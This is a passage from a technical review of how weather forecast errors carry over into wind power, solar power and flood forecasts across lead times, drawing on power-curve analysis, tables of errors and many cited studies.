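| True wind (m/s) | Wind error (m/s) | First-order power error | Exact power error | Second-order bias | Exact bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 13% | 14% | +2% | +2% |
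| 8 | 2.4 | 27% | 28% | +8% | +7% |
| 11 | 2.4 | 50% | 29% | +11% | −6% |
| 14 | 2.4 | 0% | 15% | 0% | −6% |

At 8 m/s the approximations work well, although with the larger error this is partly luck: an unlimited cubic curve would give a power error of 32%, and the limit on output happens to reduce it to 28%. At 11 m/s they fail badly, because output is already 77% of capacity. A forecast that is too windy can add at most 23 points, while one that is too calm can subtract far more, and the bias changes sign. At 14 m/s the first-order rule predicts no error because the slope is zero, but about one forecast in five falls below 12 m/s, where the curve is not flat.

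Real wind farms behave in a broadly similar way. *Forecast error of aggregated wind power* (Giebel, Sørensen and Holttinen, 2007) reports that the power curve amplifies wind errors between about 4 and 11 m/s and damps them below 3 m/s and above 12 m/s. In an example from *Standardized Error Evaluation and Decoupling Method for Wind Power Forecasting* (Yan and Li, 2025), the power error rose roughly linearly with the wind error.

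The model's own error also varies with wind speed, because gusts and rotor inertia make a farm produce different amounts of power at the same average wind speed. In Yan and Li's example, the range containing 95% of measured outputs was 49 MW wide at 4–5 m/s and 87 MW wide at 6–7 m/s. Using a single value of M for all conditions is therefore a simplification.

The signs in the table apply when the true wind is fixed and forecasts scatter around it. A forecast user instead has a fixed forecast and an uncertain true wind. If the true wind scatters evenly around a forecast of 8 m/s, the average power is higher than the power calculated from the forecast, so the power forecast is too low on average. *Uncertainty of Short-term Wind Power Forecasts* (Kariniotakis and Pinson, 2023, first submitted in 2004) describes this pattern, in which forecasts of very low output tend to be too low and forecasts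 near rated power too high. This is unavoidable at the extremes, since a farm forecast to produce nothing can only match or exceed that forecast.

Over a whole year, these biases cancel if the forecast winds have the same distribution as the real ones, because the same distribution put through the same power curve gives the same average power. A correct annual total therefore doesn't prove that the forecasts are unbiased at a particular output. *A Conditional Model of Wind Power Forecast Errors* (Wang, Shen and Liu, 2017) grouped simulated forecasts for a large wind farm in Illinois by predicted output and found that the distribution of errors differed greatly between the groups.

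### Thresholds

Turbines shut down in very strong winds, typically at around 25 m/s, to prevent damage. Output then drops from full power to zero, so the slope and curvature of the power curve don't help estimate the power error. *Weather-Driven Flexibility Reserve Procurement* (2022) notes that when the real wind crosses this limit and the forecast doesn't, the power error can be even larger than on the cubic part of the curve.

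Near the shutdown limit, the power error depends on how often the forecast falls on the wrong side of the limit. Suppose the true wind is 23 m/s and the limit is 25 m/s. With a normally distributed error of 1.2 m/s, the forecast wrongly predicts a shutdown about 5% of the time. Doubling the error to 2.4 m/s raises this to 20%, four times as often. Each false shutdown is an error of 100% of capacity, so the power RMSE rises from 22% to 45% of capacity. A large wind farm responds less abruptly because its turbines do not all reach the limit at once.

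An average score can hide errors in predicting whether a river will cross a flood threshold. *Hapi* (2026) presents a machine-learning river model and describes a test that added random errors to the rainfall input for rivers in the contiguous United States. Two days ahead, the largest rainfall errors lowered the overall score only from 0.990 to 0.987. That score was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the flow. Flood warnings need a different score, such as F1, which combines the share of floods predicted with the share of predictions that were right. For floods that occur once in 100 years on average, F1 fell from 0.269 to 0.039.

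Medium-sized rainfall errors cut the F1 score by 38% for these floods, but by only 4% for floods that occur every year and a half on average. The sizes of the added errors were not taken from a real forecasting system, so the test shows which outputs are sensitive to rainfall errors but not how much skill an operational forecast would lose.

### Timing errors in ramps

A forecast can have the right weather at the wrong time. If the quantity a downstream model predicts is changing steadily, the resulting error is about the rate of change multiplied by the delay. Suppose a front raises a wind farm's output from 20% to 80% of capacity in six hours, or by 10 percentage points an hour. If the forecast has the front arriving three hours late, the power error reaches 30 points. A six-hour delay produces the maximum error of 60 points, and a longer delay makes that error last longer.

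The forecast is perfect before and after the ramp, and its highest value, lowest value and steepest slope are also right. Its average and variability over a long period would therefore be almost correct, and only its correlation with the observations would be lower.

*AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in river forecasts. The team ran one river model with ECMWF weather forecasts from one to ten days ahead and changed nothing else. They scored the river forecasts with a version of the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, variability and bias, and is 1 for a perfect forecast. The median score at 2,003 river gauges fell from 0.663 with one-day weather forecasts to 0.215 with ten-day forecasts. Almost all of the drop came from lower correlation, which they attribute to forecast rain and other weather arriving at the wrong time. A storm forecast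 over the wrong river basin would also lower the correlation.

The median NSE was negative beyond day 5, so a constant forecast of the average flow would have had a smaller squared error. However, the test exaggerates the loss because it used forecasts with the same lead time for all 180 days of weather that the model takes as input. In practice, the weather up to the present is known fairly well, and much of a river's flow next week depends on rain and snow that have already fallen.

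How much a timing error matters depends on how the forecast is used. If the front passes within the day, a three-hour delay may hardly change the day's total energy, but an operator who has to balance supply and demand every hour still faces the full 30-point error.

### Smoothed inputs

Smoothing lowers a weather forecast's RMSE by avoiding the double penalty, but it can bias a downstream model whose response is curved. If a front is equally likely to leave a wind farm with winds of 5 m/s or 11 m/s, the idealised turbine would produce 7% or 77% of capacity, an average of 42%. A smoothed forecast would give 8 m/s, which converts to 30%.

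| Forecast | Wind RMSE (m/s) | Average power bias | Power RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 11 m/s, chosen at random | 4.2 | 0 | 49% |
| 8 m/s every time | 3.0 | −12% | 37% |
| 42% of capacity every time | – | 0 | 35% |

The smoothed wind still gives a lower power RMSE than a random choice between the two outcomes, so someone who checks only the RMSE will prefer it and may not notice that it underpredicts energy by 12% of capacity. Converting both winds to power before averaging removes the bias, as the last row shows. The same order works for an ensemble, with each member converted through the power curve separately before averaging.

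Near rated power the bias reverses, and a smoothed forecast overestimates output. If winds of 10 and 16 m/s are equally likely, the average output is 79% of capacity, but the smoothed forecast of 13 m/s gives 100%.

This bias does not cancel over a year, unlike the biases of a forecast with a realistic range of winds. For a gently curved response g, it is about −½ g″ times the variance that smoothing removed. Smoothing tends to increase with lead time, so the bias should too. *Community Research Earth Digital Intelligence Twin (CREDIT)* (2024) compared the small-scale detail in two machine-learning weather models, WXFormer and FuXi, on days 1, 5 and 10. Both lost detail as lead time increased, most clearly by day 10. A correction fitted to their day 1 forecasts might therefore be too small for later days.

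### Averaging over many sites

A grid operator usually needs the total output of many sites, and errors at different sites partly cancel. Take N equal sites whose errors each have a standard deviation of s, with an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The variance of the average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

variance = [N s² + N(N − 1) ρ s²] / N²

The standard deviation of the average is therefore

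s √[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N]

Averaging over 20 sites with independent errors reduces the error to 22% of the error at one site. With a correlation of 0.3 between sites, it is 58%, and adding more sites cannot reduce it below √0.3, or 55%. For planned wind farms with a capacity of 25 GW in the German Bight, *Short-term Forecasting of Offshore Wind Farm Production* reports that averaging reduced the error to 73%.

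Averaging can also raise the correlation between forecast and outcome, because large weather features are easier to predict. In *Systematic assessment of the effects of space averaging and time averaging* (2022), the correlation for precipitation rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 as the diameter of the averaging area grew from 100 to 1,350 km.

The benefit is likely to be smaller at longer lead times, because more of the error comes from the large-scale flow, which affects many sites at once. In the earlier temperature example, with a constant local error of 2 K, the air mass's share of the error variance at a station rose from 16% at day 1 to 48% at day 5. If 20 stations lie under the same air mass and their local errors are independent, the correlation between any two stations' errors equals that share.

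| | Day 1 | Day 5 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at one station (K) | 2.2 | 2.8 | 28% |
| Error of the 20-station average (K) | 0.97 | 2.0 | 105% |

The average is more accurate on both days, but its error doubles while the error at a single station grows by just over a quarter. A regional forecast could therefore worsen much faster than you would expect from experience at one site.

The best direct evidence for this growing correlation also comes from temperature forecasts. *Spatial Correlation in Weather Forecast Accuracy* (Jang and Matteson, 2021) examined forecasts of daily maximum temperature for 111 US cities between 2014 and 2017. Errors in the six-day forecasts formed clear regional patterns, such as a contrast between the eastern and western states, while errors in the same-day forecasts had no coherent regional pattern.

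In the global temperature forecasts that Mariya examined, the tendency of large errors to occur in many places on the same day strengthened steadily with lead time for a simple neural network. For ECMWF, it was weakest at day 3 and stronger both before and after. The estimates of this tendency in ECMWF's first 12 hours are high but very uncertain, and may partly come from the mismatch between ECMWF's analysis and ERA5.

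*A spatio-temporal stochastic pattern generator for simulation of uncertainties* (2016) shows that, in theory, model errors spread over larger areas as they build up if the errors covering small areas are short-lived, because those errors then average out over time. If errors of all sizes last equally long, the typical area they cover stays the same. The atmosphere's small features are short-lived, so the errors are more likely to spread.

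For wind, the evidence covers only the first two days. Giebel and colleagues report a study of 23 wind farms in western Denmark that fitted the correlation between wind speed errors at two farms a distance d apart with

ρ = exp(−d/λ)

The length λ grew from 62 km in the first five hours to 113 km at 42–47 hours. For farms 100 km apart, that raises the correlation from 0.20 to 0.41.

The effect on regional totals was less clear. For 30 German wind farms, the benefit of averaging depended strongly on the size of the region, up to 730 km across, but little on lead time. Other German figures in the same report show the benefit shrinking as lead time grows. The error for the whole country, relative to capacity, was 74% of the error for one of its four grid zones two hours ahead, 77% four hours ahead and 84% a day ahead. Part of that change may come from the live measurements of power output that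 are often used in forecasts for the next few hours. The idea that averaging over wind farms helps less at day 6 than at day 1 is therefore still an expectation, based on how weather errors spread and on the temperature results.

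## Solar power forecasts

Clouds cause most of the error in solar power forecasts. Astronomers can calculate the sun's position precisely years ahead, but cloud is among the variables that weather models predict worst, even one day ahead.

### From cloud to power

A weather model estimates how much sunlight its clouds let through. Its main output for solar users is global horizontal irradiance, the sunlight that reaches flat ground, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Most panels are tilted, so the forecaster first splits this total into the direct beam from the sun, B, and the diffuse light from the rest of the sky, D. Ignoring light reflected from the ground, a panel tilted by an angle β receives

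B cos θ + D (1 + cos β)/2

where θ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the panel. The last steps convert this light into electricity. Hot cells are less efficient, and the inverter, which turns direct current into alternating current, loses a little more. Chen, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting*, simulate plants this way with an inverter efficiency of 96%.

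The table shows how one error passes through the chain for a 1 kW plant. The sun is 50° above the horizon, the panels tilt 35° towards it, and the air is at 20 °C. The cells are 3 °C warmer than the air for every 100 W/m² they receive, and they lose 0.4% of their output for each degree above 25 °C, which are typical values.

| | Clear sky | Overcast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on flat ground (W/m²) | 750 | 200 | 550 |
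| Sunlight on the panels (W/m²) | 937 | 182 | 755 |
| Power output (W) | 816 | 174 | 642 |

If the forecast is for clear sky but the day is overcast, the predicted sunlight is 550 W/m² too high on flat ground and 755 W/m² too high on the panels, because tilted panels receive more direct sunlight and slightly less diffuse light than flat ground does. Errors in the temperature forecast matter much less. If the forecast air temperature is 3 °C too high under a clear sky, the predicted output falls by only 11 W.

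### The clear-sky index

To separate the effect of clouds from that of the sun's position, forecasters use the clear-sky index:

k = irradiance / irradiance under a cloudless sky

The overcast sky in the table has an index of 200/750, or 0.27. The index can briefly exceed 1 when the edges of clouds reflect extra light onto the ground. Some papers call this index the clearness index, but others use that name for the ratio of sunlight at the ground to sunlight at the top of the atmosphere.

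The index also helps when longer forecasts have coarse time steps. A straight line between three-hourly irradiance values misses the curve of the sun's path. *Validation of Short and Medium Term Operational Solar Radiation Forecasts* (Perez, Kivalov and colleagues, 2012) instead interpolates the forecast cloud cover to hourly values and then converts it to irradiance.

A solar forecast can get a good raw score even if it contains no information about the weather. In *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting*, Danner and de Meer (2026) correlated several quantities with the hourly output of two American photovoltaic systems. The height of the sun alone had a correlation of 0.79 with output in Colorado and 0.87 in Nevada. In Nevada, output at the same hour of the previous day had a correlation of 0.93, as high as irradiance estimated from satellite images.

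Including night hours also makes solar forecasts look more accurate. If half the hours are dark and the forecast correctly gives zero for them, the mean absolute error is half what it would be for daylight hours alone. The usual baseline for solar forecasts therefore assumes that yesterday's clear-sky index will persist.

### Weather error and plant-model error at two sites

Danner and de Meer mainly wanted to separate the weather forecast's error from the plant model's error. They chose small systems with fixed panels, 2.4 kW in Colorado and 6 kW in Nevada. For each system, they trained 200 small neural networks on data from 2016 to 2021 and averaged their predictions. The inputs were irradiance, air temperature, the height of the sun and the previous 24 hours of power output.

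The weather data for training came from Solcast, which sells satellite-based solar data and forecasts. For the 2022 test, Danner and de Meer ran the same plant models on Solcast's data, as a stand-in for a perfect forecast, and on real forecasts from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a US weather model with a 3 km grid. The HRRR forecasts started late in the evening and covered the next 24 hours.

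| Mean over all 24 hours | Colorado | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of forecast irradiance (W/m²) | +20.7 | +12.7 |
| Mean absolute error of forecast irradiance (W/m²) | 39.9 | 22.7 |
| Mean absolute power error with satellite weather (W per kW of capacity) | 28.1 | 28.0 |
| Mean absolute power error with forecast weather (W per kW of capacity) | 47.3 | 31.2 |
| Increase in power error | 68% | 11% |

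An error of 28 W per kW is 2.8% of capacity, or 14% of production for a system that produces 20% of its capacity on average.

The two plant models were equally accurate, so the difference between the sites comes from the weather forecasts. If mean absolute errors combine roughly as RMSEs do, weather forecast errors account for 65% of the squared power error in Colorado and 19% in Nevada. The Nevada share is probably too low, because the plant model there predicted too little power and the weather forecast predicted too much sunshine, so the two biases partly cancelled.

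Much of the weather error was bias, which users can correct. HRRR forecast too much sunshine at both sites and at all seven measuring stations that Danner and de Meer also checked. In Colorado its temperatures were 3.9 °C too high, though part of that difference may arise because the satellite-based data set used for comparison gives temperature only as an average over about 27 km.

### Why the second day is hardly worse than the first

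Danner and de Meer also found that the irradiance error "does not increase substantially on the second day". They present this as evidence against the common assumption that forecast uncertainty always grows with lead time. They do not quantify the increase, and the finding does not cover later days because HRRR forecasts end after 48 hours.

That assumption is certainly wrong for hourly irradiance, because the error returns to zero every night. A fairer test is to compare the error at the same hour on successive days. *Performance assessment of the ECMWF solar irradiation forecast in the Pampa Húmeda* (Teixeira-Branco, Alonso-Suárez and David, 2021) does this for ECMWF forecasts at seven stations in Uruguay in 2017 and 2018.

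| RMSE as a share of mean irradiance | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly value at noon | 25.4% | 27.8% | 29.3% |
| Daily total | 16.6% | 19.3% | 21.3% |

The error grows, but at noon it is only 9% larger on the second day than on the first. An increase that small could easily go unnoticed in one year of data from two sites.

The error grows slowly because much of it is present from the start. The run begins 15 hours before noon in Uruguay. If the squared error of the daily totals had grown at a constant rate from then on, the starting error would have been 14.7%, not far below the 16.6% on day 1. This is a rough extrapolation, and part of the starting error comes from comparing a grid box about 14 km wide with a single instrument. But a large starting error fits how cloud forecasts generally behave. Small features are wrong almost immediately, and the model's approximations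 cause similar errors in every run.

*Machine learning-based probabilistic forecasting of solar irradiance in Chile* (2024) shows a bias of this kind in a regional weather model, which forecast too much sunshine both 12–24 and 36–48 hours ahead. The finding about the second day is therefore compatible with steady growth in the errors of the large-scale flow. Cloud errors present from the start hide most of that growth during the first two days.

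Forecast error grows faster in proportion for daily totals of solar power than for output over shorter periods, because the daily totals start with a smaller error. Errors from clouds that arrive an hour early or late often cancel out within a day.

### Errors from day 3 to day 6

Few studies report solar forecast errors for days 3 to 6, and most are old. *Unravelling Systematic Surface Solar Irradiance Biases in NWP Models* (Ewart, Libois and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluations of medium-term radiation forecasts "sparse". Even where longer forecasts exist, researchers often test only the first day or two. For example, the EU's Copernicus service issues hourly irradiance forecasts five days ahead, but *CAMS Solar Radiation day ahead forecasts* (Schroedter-Homscheidt, Lezaca and colleagues, 2025) evaluates them one day ahead.

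The most detailed figures come from Perez and colleagues, who tested hourly forecasts at seven US stations from August 2008 to August 2009. They derived irradiance from the US National Weather Service's cloud cover forecasts. The first column of errors below shows their results averaged over the seven stations.

| Days ahead | RMSE, seven stations (W/m²) | RMSE of persistence, seven stations (W/m²) | RMSE, Nevada desert (W/m²) | RMSE, Pennsylvania (W/m²) |
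|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 182 | 139 | 152 |
| 2 | 165 | 208 | 142 | 174 |
| 3 | 169 | 220 | 147 | 179 |
| 4 | 174 | 229 | 147 | 179 |
| 5 | 181 | 230 | 141 | 188 |
| 6 | 191 | 225 | 169 | 196 |

The average error was 42% of the mean irradiance one day ahead, and it grew by only 21% over the next five days. Today's forecasts should be better. The measured errors were somewhat too low, however, because the team had adjusted the conversion from cloud to irradiance using four months of the same data. The company that sells the forecasts funded their development.

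Forecast error depended more on climate than on lead time. In the Nevada desert, it was 28% of mean irradiance one day ahead and only 34% six days ahead, while in Pennsylvania it was already 47% one day ahead. Persistence, which assumes no change from the latest day, is hard to beat where most days are sunny. In the desert it did better than the forecasts one, two, three and six days ahead, although Perez and colleagues conclude that the forecasts beat persistence at all lead times.

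Other data sets give very different growth rates:

| Forecast | Lead times compared | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly irradiance, seven US stations, 2008–09 | 1 and 6 days | 21% |
| Peak output of one rooftop system, New York State, 2016–17 | 1 and 6 days | 18% |
| Daily irradiance between 30° and 50° north, mainly Europe, 2011–12 | 1 and 5 days | 40% |
| Total solar output of Belgium, 2022 | Day ahead and week ahead | 110% |

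The Belgian figure comes from *Analyzing electric vehicle, load and photovoltaic generation uncertainty using publicly available datasets* (2024), which reports that the mean squared error of the grid operator's week-ahead forecast was 4.4 times that of its day-ahead forecast, so the RMSE was 2.1 times as large. These data sets are only roughly comparable because they use different error measures and forecasting systems. But their order fits the expected effect of averaging, which reduces the error but makes it grow proportionally faster.

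The European irradiance figures come from *Short-Term Predictability of Photovoltaic Production over Italy* (De Felice, Petitta and Ruti, 2014), which also predicts the daily output of 65 Italian plants from ECMWF forecasts. The plant models had a median error of 7.6% with observed weather, 10–12% with forecasts one day ahead, and 15–20% with forecasts ten days ahead. The error varied more with season than with lead time. In summer it stayed below 12% at every lead time, but in autumn and winter it reached about 50%. Percentage errors exaggerate this contrast because the same error in kilowatt-hours is a larger share of a dark day's output.

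The slow growth in power error for the New York rooftop probably has more to do with the plant model than with the weather. In *Weather Forecasting Error in Solar Energy Forecasting*, Sangrody, Sarailoo and colleagues (2017) found that the error in forecast cloud cover rose by 47% between day 1 and day 6, from 24 to 36 percentage points, while the power error rose by only 18%. They concluded that their neural network was robust to errors in its inputs. But its weather inputs were cloud cover, humidity and temperature, with no irradiance, so the network may have had a large error of its own that masked the effect of worse weather forecasts.

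### How climate and model type affect the error

Chen, Zhao and Chen removed the plant model's error almost entirely by using virtual plants. They calculated the output of 100 identical plants, 20 in each of five US climate zones, from past weather data. They then used six machine-learning models to predict this output for the next 24 hours from the previous 72 hours of data and a deliberately distorted weather forecast.

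The distortion copied the statistics of HRRR's errors in 2024. Its typical size, as a fraction of cloudless irradiance, was

σ = s [1 + α(1 − k)]

where s is the overall strength, k is the clear-sky index and α sets how much larger the errors are under cloud. Each hour's error also depended on the previous hour's, with a correlation that averages about 0.5 in real HRRR forecasts. The temperature errors were simpler, with a fixed bias and independent random noise.

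LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, was the most accurate model with perfect weather data, but with distorted data it had the largest error after 24 hours in every climate zone. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network that processes the hours in order and carries information forward from earlier ones, had the smallest error. The error of PatchTST, which processes the series in blocks, was nearly as small.

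| Climate zone | RMSE 24 hours ahead, relative to mean cloudless output |
|---|---|
| Arid | 0.147–0.171 |
| Humid continental | 0.255–0.305 |

The ranges cover the six models. Even the best model in the humid continental zone did much worse than the worst model in the arid zone, so climate mattered more than the choice of model.

LightGBM predicted each hour separately, so an error in one hour's forecast irradiance directly affected that hour's predicted power. The GRU and PatchTST could compare neighbouring hours and smooth out isolated errors, but this helps less when errors persist. When Chen and colleagues raised the correlation between errors in successive hours towards 0.9, the GRU and PatchTST lost accuracy, while LightGBM's error hardly changed. By day 5 or 6, a weather system may arrive a day later than forecast, causing an error that can last all day. The GRU and PatchTST may therefore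 have a smaller advantage at that range, but the experiment did not test this.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how weather forecasts worsen with lead time, because the imposed weather errors had the same typical size throughout. The power error rose mainly in the first four to eight hours, probably because recent power measurements became less useful. The virtual plants have no dirt, faults or shade, so the results exaggerate the weather's share of the error at a real plant.

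### Satellite-based and machine-learning forecasts

For the next few hours, tracking existing clouds often works better than running a weather model. Perez and colleagues extrapolated cloud movements from satellite images and found that this was more accurate than the weather forecasts up to about five hours ahead.

SolarSeer, a machine-learning model developed mainly at Microsoft, extends satellite-based forecasts to 24 hours ahead. From the last six hours of images, it predicts cloud cover over the contiguous United States on a 5 km grid, then combines this with the irradiance under a cloudless sky to predict the sunlight reaching the ground. In *SolarSeer*, Bai, Fang and colleagues (2025) report that the model's irradiance RMSE was 27% lower than HRRR's when measured against the ERA5 reanalysis, and 15% lower when measured against observations from 1,800 weather stations.

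The station result is the better guide, because SolarSeer learned from reanalysis data, which gives it an advantage when forecasts are scored against ERA5. Some of the gain may also come from smoothing. HRRR tended to predict either clear or fully overcast skies, while SolarSeer predicted more values in between, which lowers the RMSE when clouds are in the wrong place. Oddly, HRRR was only slightly better at the stations than assuming a cloudless sky every day. Bai and colleagues suggest that ERA5 and the stations differ in their irradiance patterns, but that would not explain why HRRR did so badly against the station data.

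A 24-hour limit is also too short for some day-ahead markets. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025) describes the Hungarian market, where bids for the whole next day close at noon. A 24-hour forecast issued just before noon misses the next day's afternoon. The Hungarian forecasts instead use hours 24 to 48 of ECMWF's midnight run, which arrives at 06:44 UTC.

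For days 2 to 6, the main new option is the AIFS, which has included solar radiation since February 2025. The version that Moldovan and colleagues describe works in six-hour steps, so two values can cover most of a day's sunlight in central Europe. A user who needs hourly power forecasts has to divide each value among the hours according to how sunlight varies under a clear sky, which cannot show a single cloudy hour in an otherwise bright morning.

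ECMWF's own test of AIFS, by Moldovan and colleagues, used satellite data as the truth and found that the model's radiation forecasts were about a day ahead of the IFS's in the medium range. Solcast, a forecast vendor, reports in *pv magazine's Accuracy Analysis* that AIFS has a good mean absolute error but tends to predict too little sunshine. That early analysis covers several weeks and uses Solcast's own satellite product as the truth, and the comparison maps that Solcast (2025) published are for day-ahead forecasts. Neither test is independent, and an independent one for days 3 to 6 is hard to find.

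A one-day lead may also improve solar power forecasts less than expected. In Perez and colleagues' data, the hourly error at a single site grows by only about 4% with each extra day ahead. For a national total whose forecast worsens as quickly as Belgium's, a one-day lead would cut the error by about 12%.

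## Wind power, hydropower and electricity demand forecasts

Wind power, hydropower and electricity demand respond to the weather less directly than solar power, which is nearly proportional to the sunlight on the panels. Converting wind speed to power amplifies some forecast errors and removes others, soil and snow store water for days or months, and much of the variation in demand depends on the time of day and the calendar. The same loss of weather accuracy between day 1 and day 6 therefore affects the three forecasts very differently.

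### Wind power errors by lead time

Kariniotakis and Pinson report that forecasts of a single Danish wind farm's output over the next 24 hours had an average error of 9.23% of capacity. The forecasts date from the early 2000s and used live measurements of output, which lower the error in the first few hours. The error varied widely and was 5.83% on one example day and 15.42% on another.

Forecasts for large areas are more accurate because errors at different sites partly cancel. IEA Wind (2025), the International Energy Agency's wind research programme, estimates that combining wind farms over a 500 km radius roughly halves the error.

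Few studies report the forecast error of a regional total beyond the second day. *A Machine Learning Model for Long-Term Power Generation Forecasting* (2019) does so for Italy, where the normalised RMSE for wind power rose from 10% one day ahead to 35% fifteen days ahead. If the error grew linearly, it was about 19% on day 6, nearly twice the error on day 1.

These percentages are probably not shares of capacity. The RMSE levels off at √2 times the standard deviation, so an error of 35% of capacity would require a standard deviation of about 25% of capacity, which is high for a national total. The 3.5-fold growth is more useful than the percentages.

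Other studies show how far ahead forecasts remain useful. Taylor, McSharry and Buizza (2008), in *Wind Power Density Forecasting Using Ensemble Predictions and Time Series Models*, predicted midday output at five British wind farms up to ten days ahead. Their best method, based on a corrected ECMWF ensemble, beat an average of the same date in the previous five years for about a week, but did slightly worse than that average on days 8 to 10. They calculated the "actual" power from wind measured at 10 m, using one power curve for all five farms, so the test leaves out most of the error in converting wind to power.

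Stanger, Finney and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising the use of ensemble information in numerical weather forecasts*, used real output data for the whole of Germany from 2016 to 2018. Every method they tried, including the one based on a single forecast, was at least as accurate as climatology up to seven days ahead. They attribute the improvement on the British results to a decade of better weather forecasts. But a national total is also easier to predict than a single wind farm's output, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the weather forecasts.

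The German study also shows that a country's wind fleet responds differently from a single turbine. Stanger and colleagues put the wind in each grid cell through one manufacturer's power curve and added up the results to get a modelled output, ℓ, as a fraction of national capacity. In winter, the real output followed

L = 1.31ℓ − 0.62ℓ²

The slope of this curve is 1.31 − 1.24ℓ. An error of 1 percentage point in ℓ therefore changes the prediction by 1.06 points when the modelled output is 20% of capacity, but by only 0.19 points when it is 90%. Stanger and colleagues attribute the flattening to curtailment, in which wind farms have to reduce output because the power lines are full. National forecasts are therefore least sensitive to wind errors on very windy days, although forecasters then have to predict the curtailment.

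### When the weather becomes the main source of error

At short lead times, most of the uncertainty in a single wind farm's power forecast comes from converting weather to power rather than from the weather forecast. Dantas and Browell (2025), in *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting*, measured both sources of uncertainty for 73 British wind farms, using data from 2019 to 2023 and forecasts up to a week ahead.

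They ran each member of ECMWF's ensemble through a model that predicts a range of possible outputs for given weather. The average width of that range measures the uncertainty in converting weather to output, and the spread between the members' central predictions measures the uncertainty in the weather forecast. They calculated both the width and the spread as interquartile ranges, which contain the middle half of the values.

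Suppose that the middle half of the ensemble members predict between 35% and 45% of capacity for tomorrow, a range of 10 percentage points, and that the output for any one member's weather has an interquartile range of 15 points. The conversion from weather to power is then a larger source of uncertainty than the weather forecast. If the members' range widens to 30 points by day 5 and the conversion range stays at 15, the uncertainty from the weather is twice as large as that from the conversion.

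The lead time at which weather forecast error became the main source of error in the power forecast varied between wind farms, and was usually shorter offshore. This is probably because the sea is flat, so the wind in a grid box is closer to the wind at the turbines.

The method probably puts the changeover too late. The archived ensemble data had a grid spacing of 0.5° and included wind only at 10 m, which makes the conversion less certain than it would be with wind at turbine height. Raw ensembles also tend to have too little spread at short lead times, so they understate the weather uncertainty. The study excluded periods of curtailment and assumed that each farm's available capacity was known, so a real operator would face additional errors unrelated to the weather forecast.

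### A constant part and a linear part

Kariniotakis and Pinson describe the error in forecast wind speed as a constant part plus a part that grows linearly with lead time. They attribute the constant part to weather features smaller than the model's grid, and the growing part to faults in the model and its starting state. They did not test this, and their own forecasts covered less than two days.

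*Learning to Advect* reports west–east wind errors at 850 hPa that allow a test over a longer range. A straight line fitted to the errors at days 1, 3 and 5 gives 1.02 m/s plus 0.58 m/s per day of lead time.

| Lead time (days) | Measured RMSE (m/s) | Straight line (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.68 | 2.76 |
| 5 | 3.97 | 3.93 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

The line fits well from day 1 to day 6. It also comes close on day 10, which was not part of the fit, but it cannot hold beyond about 12 days, when it would pass the saturation level of 8.2 m/s.

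The proposed explanation, that the constant 1.02 m/s comes from small local features, is less convincing. These forecasts were scored against a gridded reanalysis, not instrument readings, so such features cannot account for most of it. Much of it probably comes from disagreement between two analyses and from errors that grow quickly on the first day.

Forecasts for a real site also have representativeness mismatch, which *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026) calls location error and treats separately from forecast error. An independent location error of 2 m/s would raise the errors in the table to 2.6 m/s on day 1 and 4.4 m/s on day 5. Simply adding the two errors would overstate the totals, at 3.6 and 6.0 m/s.

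*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) found that wind forecast errors increased with lead time but varied more between stations than between lead times. A single national value for the constant part of the error would therefore be of little use at a particular wind farm.

### Machine-learning weather forecasts for wind farms

The Norwegian study compared ECMWF's main forecast with two machine-learning models, GraphCast and FourCastNet 3. Their average errors were 2.89, 2.94 and 2.96 m/s respectively, so the choice of model made little difference. All three underpredicted strong winds. When the wind is below a turbine's rated speed, this bias makes the power forecast too low as well.

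*Supporting renewable energy planning and operation with data-driven high-resolution ensemble weather forecast* (2025) gives an example of the same fault. In a ten-day forecast from 24 August 2023, two machine-learning methods for adding local detail greatly underestimated the strong winds of 28 and 29 August (days 4 and 5). A third method, which generates an ensemble of detailed wind maps, came closer to the station measurements. This is a single case, but smoothing starts to matter at that range.

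Training on measurements from the site can produce larger gains. In *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid*, Bodnar, Rousseau-Rizzi and colleagues (2025) adapted a machine-learning weather model to the network of Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility. They trained it on data that included measurements from masts beside wind farms, and tested it on forecasts 6 to 72 hours ahead. Its mean absolute error for wind at turbine height was 15% lower than that of the IFS.

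Some of this gain probably comes from learning the local conditions at each mast, which a simple statistical correction of the IFS could also do. The team came from Hydro-Québec and Silurian AI, the company that developed the model.

The same model predicts icing, which can sharply cut a wind farm's output even when the wind doesn't change. Bodnar and colleagues scored its warnings for the next 24 hours by average precision, the share of warnings that prove correct, averaged over all warning thresholds. The model scored 0.73 and climatology scored 0.62, so much of the model's score reflects when and where ice usually forms.

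Tests that extend from weather forecasts to power output are harder to find, especially beyond day 2. Canaydin (2025), in *Application of data-driven weather models in short-term wind power forecasting*, used Pangu-Weather with generation data from Belgium's grid operator and reports more accurate and timelier short-term forecasts. Van Poecke, Van Ginderachter and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Wind Power into Graph-Based Limited-Area Weather Forecasting Models*, build wind power into a regional machine-learning weather model instead of predicting it in a separate step. *Operational Wind Speed Forecasts for Chile’s Electric Grid* (2024) presents a system based on GraphCast that forecasts wind speed, rather than power, for days 2 to 10.

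The size of the benefit at days 3 to 6 is therefore uncertain. If the AIFS's one-day lead at 100 m holds at real turbines, it would cut the wind error on day 5 by about 16%, assuming the error grows as it does at 850 hPa. The power error would usually fall by less, because the error in converting wind to power would remain.

### How a river basin damps rainfall errors
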